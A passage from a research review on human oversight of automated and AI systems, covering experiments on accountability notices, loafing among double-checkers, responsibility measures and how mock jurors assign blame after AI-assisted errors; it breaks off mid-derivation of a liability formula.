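Overseers often learn from a notice or a policy that they are responsible. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested one such notice on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants. A dashboard scored the applicants, and the researchers had planted three errors in the scores for each job. Two applicants scored too high despite lacking an essential requirement, and one scored too low because the system had not recognised an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

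Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information before deciding. Another group read about the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Its members also read that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment, were responsible for the decision, and would later answer questions about their reasoning.

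The software recorded which pages participants opened and for how long. The table gives averages for the first job, with the times for all pages about individual applicants added together.

| Group | Detailed pages opened | Seconds on applicants' pages | Suitable applicants chosen, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 8.3 | 310 | 4.10 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 231 | 4.39 |
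| Responsibility notice | 10.5 | 286 | 4.16 |

The group with the warning opened significantly more of the detailed pages than the group with basic instructions, but the group with the responsibility notice did not. For the second job, the warning led people to spend more time on transcripts of the applicants' chatbot conversations, and the responsibility notice again had no significant effect. Neither message significantly improved the choice of applicants for either job.

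Based on these results, Kupfer and colleagues recommend telling users about system errors, but the evidence for a warning is weaker than it looks from the page counts alone. The warned group opened more pages for the first job but spent less total time on them. For the second job, all three groups spent between 334 and 344 seconds. The warning seems to have had more effect on where people looked than on how long they looked. The extra time on transcripts could not have exposed the planted errors, because the errors were not in the transcripts.

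The experiment also doesn't rule out a benefit from the responsibility notice. People who received it opened 2.15 more detailed pages than those with basic instructions, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 fewer to 8.2 more. That range includes the warning's 6.9-page increase. The 4.7-page difference between the warning and the responsibility notice could also be due to chance. Both messages told people to verify the scores, so the experiment mainly compared two reasons for checking, rather than responsibility with no responsibility.

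The task may have been too easy to show any benefit in the final choices, since every group averaged more than four suitable applicants out of five. People who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. As with the pilots, part of this relationship may come from differences between people, since a careful participant could be both better at judging applicants and more inclined to open pages.

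Participants who had read the responsibility notice reported feeling more responsible, scoring 3.50 out of 5 against 2.64 for those with basic instructions. However, the question asked whether participants had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under the data protection law, and only the notice group had read about that law. Their higher score may reflect their memory of the notice rather than a stronger feeling of responsibility.

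Kupfer and colleagues suggest two reasons why they found no effect. The first draws on Skitka's finding that responsibility is hard to vary in an experiment because participants already expect someone to evaluate them. The second is that people perform better when they answer for how they decide, but not when they answer for the outcome. The second explanation fits their experiment poorly, because the notice told participants that they would have to explain their reasoning.

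### Answering for the process or the outcome

Under process accountability, people must explain how they reached a decision and are judged on how well they went about it, while under outcome accountability they are judged on the result. The distinction resembles the legal one between negligence, which depends on the care taken, and strict liability, which depends on the harm. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it, or makes it worse. Later experiments have generally favoured process accountability.

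*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes several benefits of holding people accountable for how they make decisions. For example, people who have to explain their reasoning make better-calibrated probability judgements and are less inclined to keep investing in a failing project. One proposed reason is that they know they won't be criticised if their method was defensible, whereas the stress of answering for an uncertain outcome may make people think less flexibly.

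Process accountability should increase vigilance if it also makes people search more thoroughly, but the evidence that it does is mixed. *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's dissertation on accountability, cites an eye-tracking experiment in which people who answered for their process searched more than people who answered for outcomes. An earlier experiment found no difference in how much information the two groups acquired. Sluga found only one study that measured stress, and it reported similar levels under both kinds of accountability.

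The best kind of accountability may depend on the task. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) challenged the view that process accountability is always better. According to Patil and colleagues' summary, outcome accountability led to worse judgements on simple tasks that people could analyse piece by piece, but better judgements on tasks where they had to take in a whole pattern. Comparing an AI's loan recommendation with a list of lending criteria is closer to the first kind of task, while noticing that a scan looks wrong overall may be closer to the second.

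The laboratory comparison between process and outcome accountability is not entirely fair. Patil and colleagues point out that participants who answered for their process usually expected to be interviewed about their reasoning, while those who answered for outcomes sometimes only received a bonus for good results, without being asked for their views. Some of the apparent advantage of process accountability may therefore come from being treated as someone worth listening to.

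Laboratory participants also seldom knew which procedures their evaluator would approve of, so they had to work out what they could defend. Employers often specify the procedure, and Patil and colleagues warn that people may then follow a poor one because it is accepted. If a company's checklist for AI-written code requires the reviewer to run the automated tests and read each changed line, a reviewer can complete it, justify every step and still approve a change like Moonwell's, whose fault appeared only in the resulting price.

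Few researchers have independently repeated this work. Sluga notes a failed attempt to repeat the finding that process accountability makes people less likely to persist with a failing project. One of the dissertation's experiments came close to measuring vigilance by tracking the eye movements of professional loan officers as they made 30 choices between pairs of fictional companies. Those with greater accountability may have inspected slightly more of the information, but the estimate was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The task involved no AI, and the accountability was hypothetical.

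### When people say what the audience wants to hear

Accountability can also lead people to shift towards their audience's view. Sluga explains this through a model by Philip Tetlock, in which people want approval but also want to avoid mental effort. If they know what the audience thinks, agreeing with it satisfies both wishes. If they don't know, they have to consider possible objections. In one of Tetlock's experiments, people who had to justify their opinions on controversial issues moved towards the audience's view when they knew it, and thought in more complex ways when they did not.

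In performance reviews, for example, managers who have to explain their ratings to the employees they rate tend to be too generous. Hall (2015) includes such flawed evaluations in what researchers have called the "dark side" of accountability, along with wasted resources and more stereotyping by age.

*Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study, found similar behaviour among professionals. Staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

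An overseer usually knows what the person they answer to wants. A reviewer whose manager is impatient to release a product can expect fewer questions about an approval than about a delay. More accountability to that manager could lower the catch rate, because even a reviewer who reads the work carefully may be less willing to report a fault. Accountability to someone with a different interest, such as a security team that wants faults found, would tend to raise it. Sluga suggests a similar remedy for generous performance ratings, in which managers also answer to a committee that compares their ratings.

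When the demand for an explanation comes after people have committed themselves, they tend to defend what they did, a reaction called defensive bolstering. A business simulation that Sluga describes suggests that people commit most strongly to a failing course of action when they have a sceptical audience and little job security. An overseer who has approved an AI's work and then hears that it may be faulty could be in that position. Asking the overseer to justify the approval might produce a better defence of it instead of the second check the organisation needs.

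### Allocation, wording and timing

Most of these experiments changed whether people had to explain themselves. Only Liu and Wu changed how much of the responsibility belonged to the developer, so the direct evidence on allocation comes from one experiment with small groups. That experiment gives some reason to worry about equal sharing, and it suggests that putting all the responsibility on a professional may do little to increase vigilance if professionals already assume that they carry it. That would fit the pilots' result, but it does not explain why the responsibility notice did not significantly increase checking among Kupfer and colleagues' students, who had no professional duty.

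The wording of a message can determine what people think they will have to answer for. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment, accountability helped only when it covered accuracy or overall performance. Tone may matter too. According to Patil and colleagues, changing one or two words can turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand, or curiosity into an accusation. People tend to react badly when they feel that an organisation regards them as lazy or incompetent. A notice about legal obligations could easily give that impression, so even if it failed, a better-worded request might still work.

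The evidence favours telling people that they are accountable before they start. In another experiment by Tetlock that Sluga describes, people gave too much weight to whatever information they saw first. Knowing that they would have to justify their judgement reduced this, but only if they knew before they saw the evidence. Many overseers see the AI's answer first, so a message about accountability that appears with the "approve" button may come too late to affect how they read that answer.

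The disagreement cues in Liu and Wu's experiment came later than that, after the physicians had made their own first diagnosis, and accuracy still improved. Their final decision was still open, so they had less need to defend themselves than someone whose approval had already taken effect. An early message and a late cue could also help with different errors, because the message could encourage an independent look at every case and the cue a closer look at disputed ones.

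No one knows how long these effects last. Wilkins points out that most accountability experiments are short, and that a system that has to keep renewing people's sense of accountability may not be practical. Liu and Wu suggest that clinicians might come to ignore the cues in their experiment, as they do other frequent alerts. Each physician in the experiment could see at most ten cues, one for each case, while a clinician who uses AI all day might see that many in a morning.

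## Experiments in which checking is shared with a partner

In most accountability experiments, one person checks one automated system. Real work often involves more than one checker, as at Moonwell, where each reviewer could expect someone else to look too. A second checker adds another chance to catch an error, but may also lead the first to check less.

### Loafing, diffusion of responsibility and trust

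Social loafing means putting less effort into a task in a team than one would alone. Skitka cites an experiment in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) write in *Lean back or lean in?* that people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, when team members duplicate each other's work, and when their partner performs well.

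One possible cause of loafing is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task because others share it. In *Losing Control in Social Situations*, players felt less in control of an outcome when another player was present, whether they lost many points or few, so they were not simply shifting the blame for bad results. But loafing can have other causes, such as expecting that nobody will notice the effort.

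Checking less because a partner is reliable is different from loafing, since a check can take more time than it saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking every line of an AI-drafted financial brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error results in ten lost hours. If the error rate is below 4.5%, the reviewer saves time on average by skipping the full check. The paper tested this rule on an AI reviewer, so it doesn't show whether people follow it.

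An experimenter could separate loafing from trust by keeping the partner's accuracy the same and varying only whether anyone can tell who did which part of the work. Loafers would check less when their work was anonymous, while people who relied on their partner only out of trust would check the same amount either way.

### A robot that inspects first

Cymek and colleagues asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Twenty-two students worked alone. The other 20 double-checked boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected first, with red marks around the defects it had found. The researchers had scripted the marks, which covered every defect in the first 240 images but missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80. Each image was blurred except for a small square that the student moved with a mouse, so the software could record where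 students looked and for how long.

Students working with the robot found an average of 3.30 of the five unmarked defects (66%), while students working alone found 4.23 of the same five (85%). Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each image and took about the same time, so a log of their activity would not have revealed the problem. They also gave similar ratings of their effort, their performance and how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students working with the robot kept moving the square across the boards but paid less attention to what it showed.

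Loafing is only one possible explanation, because people tend to miss things that they rarely find, even when they work alone. The robot's partners had searched 240 images without finding any defect that it had missed, so they had good reason not to expect one. The students working alone had been finding defects regularly. The two groups rated their responsibility similarly, which doesn't support diffusion of responsibility as an explanation, although one question put to 42 people could reveal only a large difference.

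The evidence for any effect is also fairly weak. The reported P value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The students signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, on either working with robots or visual inspection, so the groups may have differed from the start.

The robot was useful despite its partners' lower catch rate. If students left its correct marks in place, an average of 1.7 of the 96 defects would get past both of them, compared with about 19 missed by students working alone. If the robot's partners had searched as well as the students working alone, about 0.8 defects would have got through, roughly half as many.

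### Two human inspectors

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) tested whether letting a second inspector see what the first one found affects inspection effort. Participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise among similar-looking Fs. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. The paired participants' computers were not connected, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

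In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. Neither inspector loafed. First inspectors found 50% of the targets, second inspectors 46% and people working alone 40%, differences that could be due to chance. Together, the pairs found 71%, close to the roughly 73% expected if two inspectors with those individual rates worked independently, so they gained nearly the full benefit of a second check. They also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 against 1.6 for people working alone.

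In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks they believed their partner had made. These marks were correct and complete for the first three-quarters of the images, then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked.

| Position | Seconds per image | Targets found in the last quarter, out of nine | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.62 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| First inspector | 8.89 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
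| Second inspector | 7.02 | 3.05 | 0.42 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone, so they were not loafing by the usual definition. About two-thirds of the gap between first and second inspectors arose because first inspectors spent longer than people working alone, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. First inspectors knew that a colleague would see their marks, which may have made them more careful, as accountability can.

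The second inspectors raised very few false alarms, which suggests that they were reluctant to mark anything their partner had not. They were also somewhat less likely than first inspectors to say they had worked as hard as they would have alone (P = 0.051). If they did make less effort, they may have known it, unlike the students who worked with the robot.

These experiments had only about 20 people in each position, so they could detect only large effects. Cymek describes earlier experiments that did find loafing. In one, participants in a simulated chemical plant had three tasks at once, including quality control. Second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less, and they did not put the effort they saved into their other tasks, as they would have if they were sensibly reallocating their attention. When they could not see the verdicts, they did not loaf. In another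 experiment, people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable reviewer had checked it before them, but not when the reviewer was less reliable. Either trust or loafing could explain that result.

In the worst result that Cymek describes, two people monitored a plant at the same time. Each checked the automation so much less than a person working alone that together they did not check significantly more than one person did.

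### Crews, prompts and named reviewers

The second study in Skitka's NASA report tested whether a colleague could prevent the errors students had made with a fallible cockpit aid. In the first study, students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. In the second, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in crews of two. In each crew, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and worked through 75 multiplication problems.

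Pilots with and without a co-pilot missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and followed an average of 3.25 of its six wrong directives. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either kind of error. If one person misses 31% of the unannounced events, two people watching independently should both miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. The experiment was probably large enough to detect an improvement of that size. But doing arithmetic may have kept the co-pilots from watching closely, so the result does not show that anyone loafed.

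Skitka also found that adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's directives had no effect. Students told only that they could verify the directives followed 3.84 of the six wrong ones on average. Those told that they must verify them followed 3.31, which was not a significant improvement, and those also warned about both kinds of automation error followed 2.59. None of this training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

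A field experiment at Meta tested a more direct way to counter diffusion of responsibility. Engineers there often ask a whole team to review a code change, so no particular person has to do it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial covering 12,500 code authors, in which software named one suitable reviewer whenever an author had asked only a team. Changes then spent 11.6% less time in review, with no sign that reviewers rushed. Naming someone evidently led people to act sooner, but the trial did not measure how many defects they caught.

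People may share responsibility less readily with an AI system than with another person. In the first of four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 302 people considered a case of discrimination in bank lending. They rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI system and 41 when it was a person. The effect was small, and the ratings don't show whether anyone would have checked the loans more carefully.

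### How much the overseer contributes

An overseer who tries hard may still have little to add to a very accurate system. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of the person's causal responsibility, meaning the share of the variation in outcomes that the person uniquely contributes. When the overseer makes the final decision, the formula is:

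human share = H(X | Y) ÷ H(X)

X is the final decision and Y is the system's recommendation. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero for a certain outcome and one bit for a fair coin toss. H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the recommendation is known. The human share is zero if the overseer always follows the system, because no uncertainty remains, and 100% if the decision is unrelated to the recommendation.

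Suppose a system sorts parts into sound and defective. Half the parts are defective, and the system is right 95% of the time for both kinds. The overseer is right 70% of the time without the system's help, and their errors are independent of the system's. When the two disagree, the system is right 89% of the time, so the overseer does best by accepting every recommendation.

| What the overseer does | Human share | Correct decisions |
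|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 0% | 95% |
| Reverses one in 20 at random | 29% | 90.5% |
| Always follows their own judgement | 90% | 70% |

Holding this overseer liable for every error would not change any figure in the table. Accepting every recommendation would still minimize the overseer's losses, and the overseer would be liable for the 5% of cases in which the system was wrong. Liability could help only if it led the overseer to acquire better information or skill.

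Oversight can be useful even when the human share is small. If a system errs once in 1,000 cases and the overseer corrects every error without changing anything else, the catch rate is 100% but the human share is about 1%. The share measures how much the person influences decisions, not whether that influence is good.

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the formula with the behaviour of 60 students who played factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, with help from a system that showed a red or green signal. The judgement was harder for half of the students, and every student used both a less accurate and a more accurate system.

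| Student | System | Best human share | Actual human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% |

The less accurate students did the reverse of loafing: they relied far too little on the better system, and would have done better by simply obeying its signal. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) similarly reports that people steering through rings made more control movements with an AI teammate than in all-human teams, and that the mixed teams performed worse.

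### How users and observers judge that contribution

The students in the factory experiment had a fairly accurate sense of how much they contributed with each system. Outside observers may find this harder to judge. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), one member of each pair made decisions with automated help while the other watched. Users and observers gave similar assessments overall, but the observers gave too little weight to the system's abilities when judging the user's share. The users were also biased, tending to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limitations.

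*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) reports a larger gap in an Israeli dairy. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts a cleaning cycle. The alert is right 99.975% of the time, while operators estimated that their own memory of which tanks were full was right 90% of the time. When the sensor indicates that a tank is empty but the operator believes it still holds milk, the tank is empty about 99.8% of the time. Cleaning a tank that still holds milk costs an average of 5,040 shekels and an unnecessary inspection costs 750, so the operator should obey every alert, which makes the operator's causal share zero.

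Douer and colleagues asked five dairy employees about a story in which a false alert led an operator to ruin 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The one control-room operator in the group assigned little responsibility to the operator in the story, while the other four, including two senior managers, assigned full responsibility. Some argued that the operator should have consulted the shift supervisor, who had filled the tank half an hour earlier. Doing so would have prevented this loss, but by the dairy's figures, asking before every cleaning would save only about 1.3 shekels per alert. The researchers treat the five responses as anecdotal.

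If managers judge overseers this way, an overseer who expects to be blamed for every error may override a good system just to show they are doing something. Douer and Meyer warn that users who rightly feel they contribute little may interfere more than necessary.

### When a second checker is worth adding

If two checkers each catch 70% of errors and work independently, together they catch 91%, because the second catches 70% of the 30% that the first missed. The pair would do worse than one person working at full effort only if loafing lowered each person's catch rate from 70% to below about 45%.

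Two diligent checkers can also miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors are easy, so that each person catches 95% of them, and half are hard, so that each catches 45%. Each person catches 70% overall, but together they catch only about 85%, even if they never communicate. AI reviewers built on the same model may miss even more of the same errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested several configurations of one model family on labelling documents, and cautions that agreement between them is not independent evidence that a label is right. This dependence also matters when a safety case multiplies the failure rates of several checks.

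Requiring two people to check does not make their checks independent. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines, but the second nurse often knows the first one's answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, cite an observational study in which only about 1% of checks were fully independent. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, calls the second checks there "performative at best". One nurse explained why repeating a check seemed pointless: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That reasoning may be reasonable for a familiar medicine, but the second signature then adds little evidence that the dose is correct.

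An organisation can hide an AI reviewer's comments until the human reviewer has finished, but the human still has to see the AI-written code to check it. It can also give reviewers different tasks. At Moonwell, one person could have read the code while another compared the resulting price with the market price. The second person would have been less likely to miss the same errors as the first, and would have had less reason to assume that someone else had already done the job.

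## Studies of how people assign blame after an AI-assisted error

When no checker catches an error, jurors, managers and the public decide whom to blame, and their judgement may differ from the written rule. An overseer who wants to avoid blame has to anticipate that judgement. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study, one doctor thought that if a psychiatrist trusted a machine and the patient died, "It's still the psychiatrist's fault". Others worried about their legal position if they departed from the AI's advice. Several experiments have tested whether people judge following or rejecting the advice more harshly, usually by asking volunteers to read a short case and act as jurors.

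### Following a wrong AI or overruling a right one

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked US adults to judge a physician's treatment of a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends a dose of a chemotherapy drug, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. The physician either accepts the recommendation or rejects it and gives the other dose. The treatment harms the patient in every version, so a physician who accepted the advice followed a wrong recommendation. The researchers treat a physician who rejected it as having overruled a correct one. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, with a higher rating meaning less liability. About 2,000 people took part, but a third failed the comprehension checks, which is the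 main reason the analysis covers only 1,356.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts and have no juries in these cases. All participants in both studies judged someone else's decision, although the physicians might one day face a similar choice.

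| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted advice to give the nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice, gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice, gave the nonstandard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

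(Tacconelli and colleagues print the 6.07 as 60.07, but their statistical tests imply the lower figure.)

Every group judged the physician who rejected standard advice most harshly. That physician both overruled the AI and gave five times the normal dose, so separating the two effects requires comparing physicians who gave the same dose. In the 2020 sample, agreeing with the AI raised a physician's rating by 1.22 points at either dose, almost twice the 0.68-point gain from giving the standard dose.

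By 2023, agreeing with the AI improved a physician's rating among US adults by only 0.42 points. Tacconelli and colleagues call their result a replication, and the four physicians ranked in the same order as before, but the benefit of agreeing with the AI was about a third of its earlier size. Averaged over the two doses, the benefit was about 0.5 points among German physicians and 0.2 among German adults.

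When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, all three later groups rated accepting and rejecting it about equally, and the 2020 group slightly preferred accepting it. These ratings give little support to the view of legal scholars who had expected malpractice law to discourage physicians from following unusual AI advice because the law favours standard care.

Neither experiment included a physician who worked without AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues did include one in an experiment that Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes. More than 1,300 laypeople considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. Some also learned how often the AI made mistakes. These participants were observers too, and the researchers deliberately recruited no radiologists. In the brain-bleed case,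 the share who sided with the patient varied widely:

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and its false omission rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of the AI's "nothing abnormal" results that are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and that learning about its errors gives them more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. That cannot explain the drop from 50% to 33%, because in those versions the radiologist and the AI agreed. A low error rate may instead have made trusting the AI seem reasonable, or made the bleed seem unusually hard to see.

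### Reading the scan twice

The same research group then tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects blame. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's output and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who read it twice. If the groups were about equal in size, that 22-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 11 points.

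Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist who read the scan twice, even though that radiologist missed the bleed both times. They seem to have been judging the effort, as they are supposed to under a negligence rule. The 53% is also close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, so a second reading may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with a correct AI, although the two figures come from different groups of jurors.

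Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, that two readings take a practice longer but reduce liability when the radiologist misses an abnormality. According to a news report in AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second reading also protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality too. The jurors were again observers, and none heard the opposing expert witnesses who would appear in a real trial.

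### The moral crumple zone

The radiology jurors had to judge only one person, but after many accidents with automated systems, people must choose between blaming an operator, a machine and the company behind it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that they often blame the nearest human, even when that person could have done little to prevent the failure. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

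One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with the filters that clogged and started the accident. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

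The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how formal rules can have the same effect. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly and stalled the aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The rules have no category for a failure in the handover itself, so a bad handover can only be classified as the pilot's failure.

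Elish expected self-driving cars to create more such cases. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in emergency braking did not operate while the software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that "human-in-the-loop" arrangements for newer AI systems similarly move liability to users while providers disclaim responsibility for harm.

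The operators in these cases did make serious mistakes, but Elish claims that they received more blame than their degree of control justified. Three well-known accidents cannot show how often this happens. Elish also describes a case in which newspapers blamed the computer rather than the operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses after its operators entered commands quickly. The operators could not tell that anything was wrong. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has established the cause.

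### Experiments on human and machine blame

Experiments can hold the machine's mistake constant and vary only whether a human was involved. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, did this by giving observers stories about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a primary driver and a secondary driver who should step in if the first makes a mistake, and either driver can be a human or a machine.

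When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, and they blamed humans and machines about equally, with average ratings of 53 and 50. When the primary driver failed to swerve away from the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, participants in the first study blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine. They gave a machine driver an average rating of 68 if another machine was monitoring it, but 57 if a human was. In the second study, participants gave a fully autonomous car an average rating of 76 and a car with a human monitor 60. These ratings combined blame for the car and its manufacturer, so participants blamed the manufacturer less when a human monitor also failed to intervene, even though its car had made the same mistake.

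This supports only part of Elish's argument. People blame the machine less when a human monitor also misses the error, but they do not automatically blame the human when only the machine has failed. The difference disappeared when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested with 250 observers whether blame depends on the driver's ability to prevent the crash, which Awad and colleagues did not vary. Participants read about a partly automated car that drove itself successfully for a long time, then suddenly asked the driver to take over, which the driver failed to do. Some read that the driver had been paying full attention, and others that the driver had been using the entertainment system or that the driver's mind had wandered.

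Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed them about 10 points more than attentive drivers on a 100-point scale. They were not significantly more lenient towards drivers whose minds had wandered than towards those whose distraction was deliberate. They rated the driver's responsibility 56 points higher than the manufacturer's and 65 points higher than the vehicle's.

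It can be fair to blame people for losing the ability to act, as when a driver chose to read the news. It is harder to justify blaming someone equally for losing concentration during a monotonous task, since human-factors research has found that people supervising automation commonly do. Beckers and colleagues cite other experiments in which people did shift blame to the vehicle or its maker when the driver had no means of overriding it. People may therefore hold a driver responsible because the car has a steering wheel, even if the driver had no time to use it.

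*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues) compares AI teammates with human ones in four studies. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between a human and a teammate, where 100 meant the human was fully responsible. In the first study, people took slightly more responsibility for a lending error when their teammate was an AI system. The other three studies found larger effects.

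| Study | Who judged | Human's share with an AI teammate | Human's share with a human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, serious harm | Observers | 65 | 51 |
| 2, minor harm | Observers | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | People imagining themselves in the team | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | Observers | 64 | 55 |
| 4 | People imagining themselves in the team | 56 | 45 |

Participants saw the AI as less free to choose its actions than a human colleague. In the second study, this difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Ratings of the AI's mental abilities did not help explain the effect.

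The slider let participants divide responsibility only between the employee and the machine. Someone who thought a machine could not be responsible for anything, and wanted to blame the company that built it, had to assign that responsibility to the employee. The higher human share may therefore partly measure reluctance to blame a machine. All four studies also used imagined cases at a bank, and the researchers did not register their plans in advance. Still, observers in the fourth study assigned the human eight points more responsibility than people assigned themselves in the same position, which suggests that overseers may underestimate how much others will blame them.

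### When overseers have no real choice

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants did an oversight task and then rated their own responsibility. They watched ten videos of flights by a simulated delivery drone. When the drone got into difficulty, an alarm sounded and six possible actions appeared. An AI system let some participants choose from all six and others from only four, two or one, greying out the rest as unsafe. Participants could also reject every action. In the last flight, every available action led to a crash.

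Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, whose ratings did not detectably differ. Those with one option also chose successfully more often in the earlier flights, because they had little chance to choose wrongly. Cutting six options to two did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of cases, which suggests they did not see rejection as a real alternative.

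The participants with a single option felt less responsible but did not hold the developer more responsible, so some of the responsibility that human oversight was supposed to secure apparently fell to nobody. The same could happen in an organisation that gives its overseers only an "approve" button, while outsiders continue to blame the person who pressed it. But the alarm signalled when participants should act, so Faas and colleagues did not test whether people who feel less responsible also watch less closely.

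### The incentive to defer

None of these studies measured how blame affects vigilance, so the following is an inference about how an overseer would behave if they expected this pattern of blame and wanted to protect themselves.

Suppose a physician disagrees with an AI about which of two treatments a patient needs, and exactly one of them is right. Let p be the chance, in the physician's own opinion, that the AI is right. Let F be the chance of being found liable after following a wrong AI, and R the chance after rejecting a right one. Following the AI minimises expected liability if:

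(1 − p)F < pR

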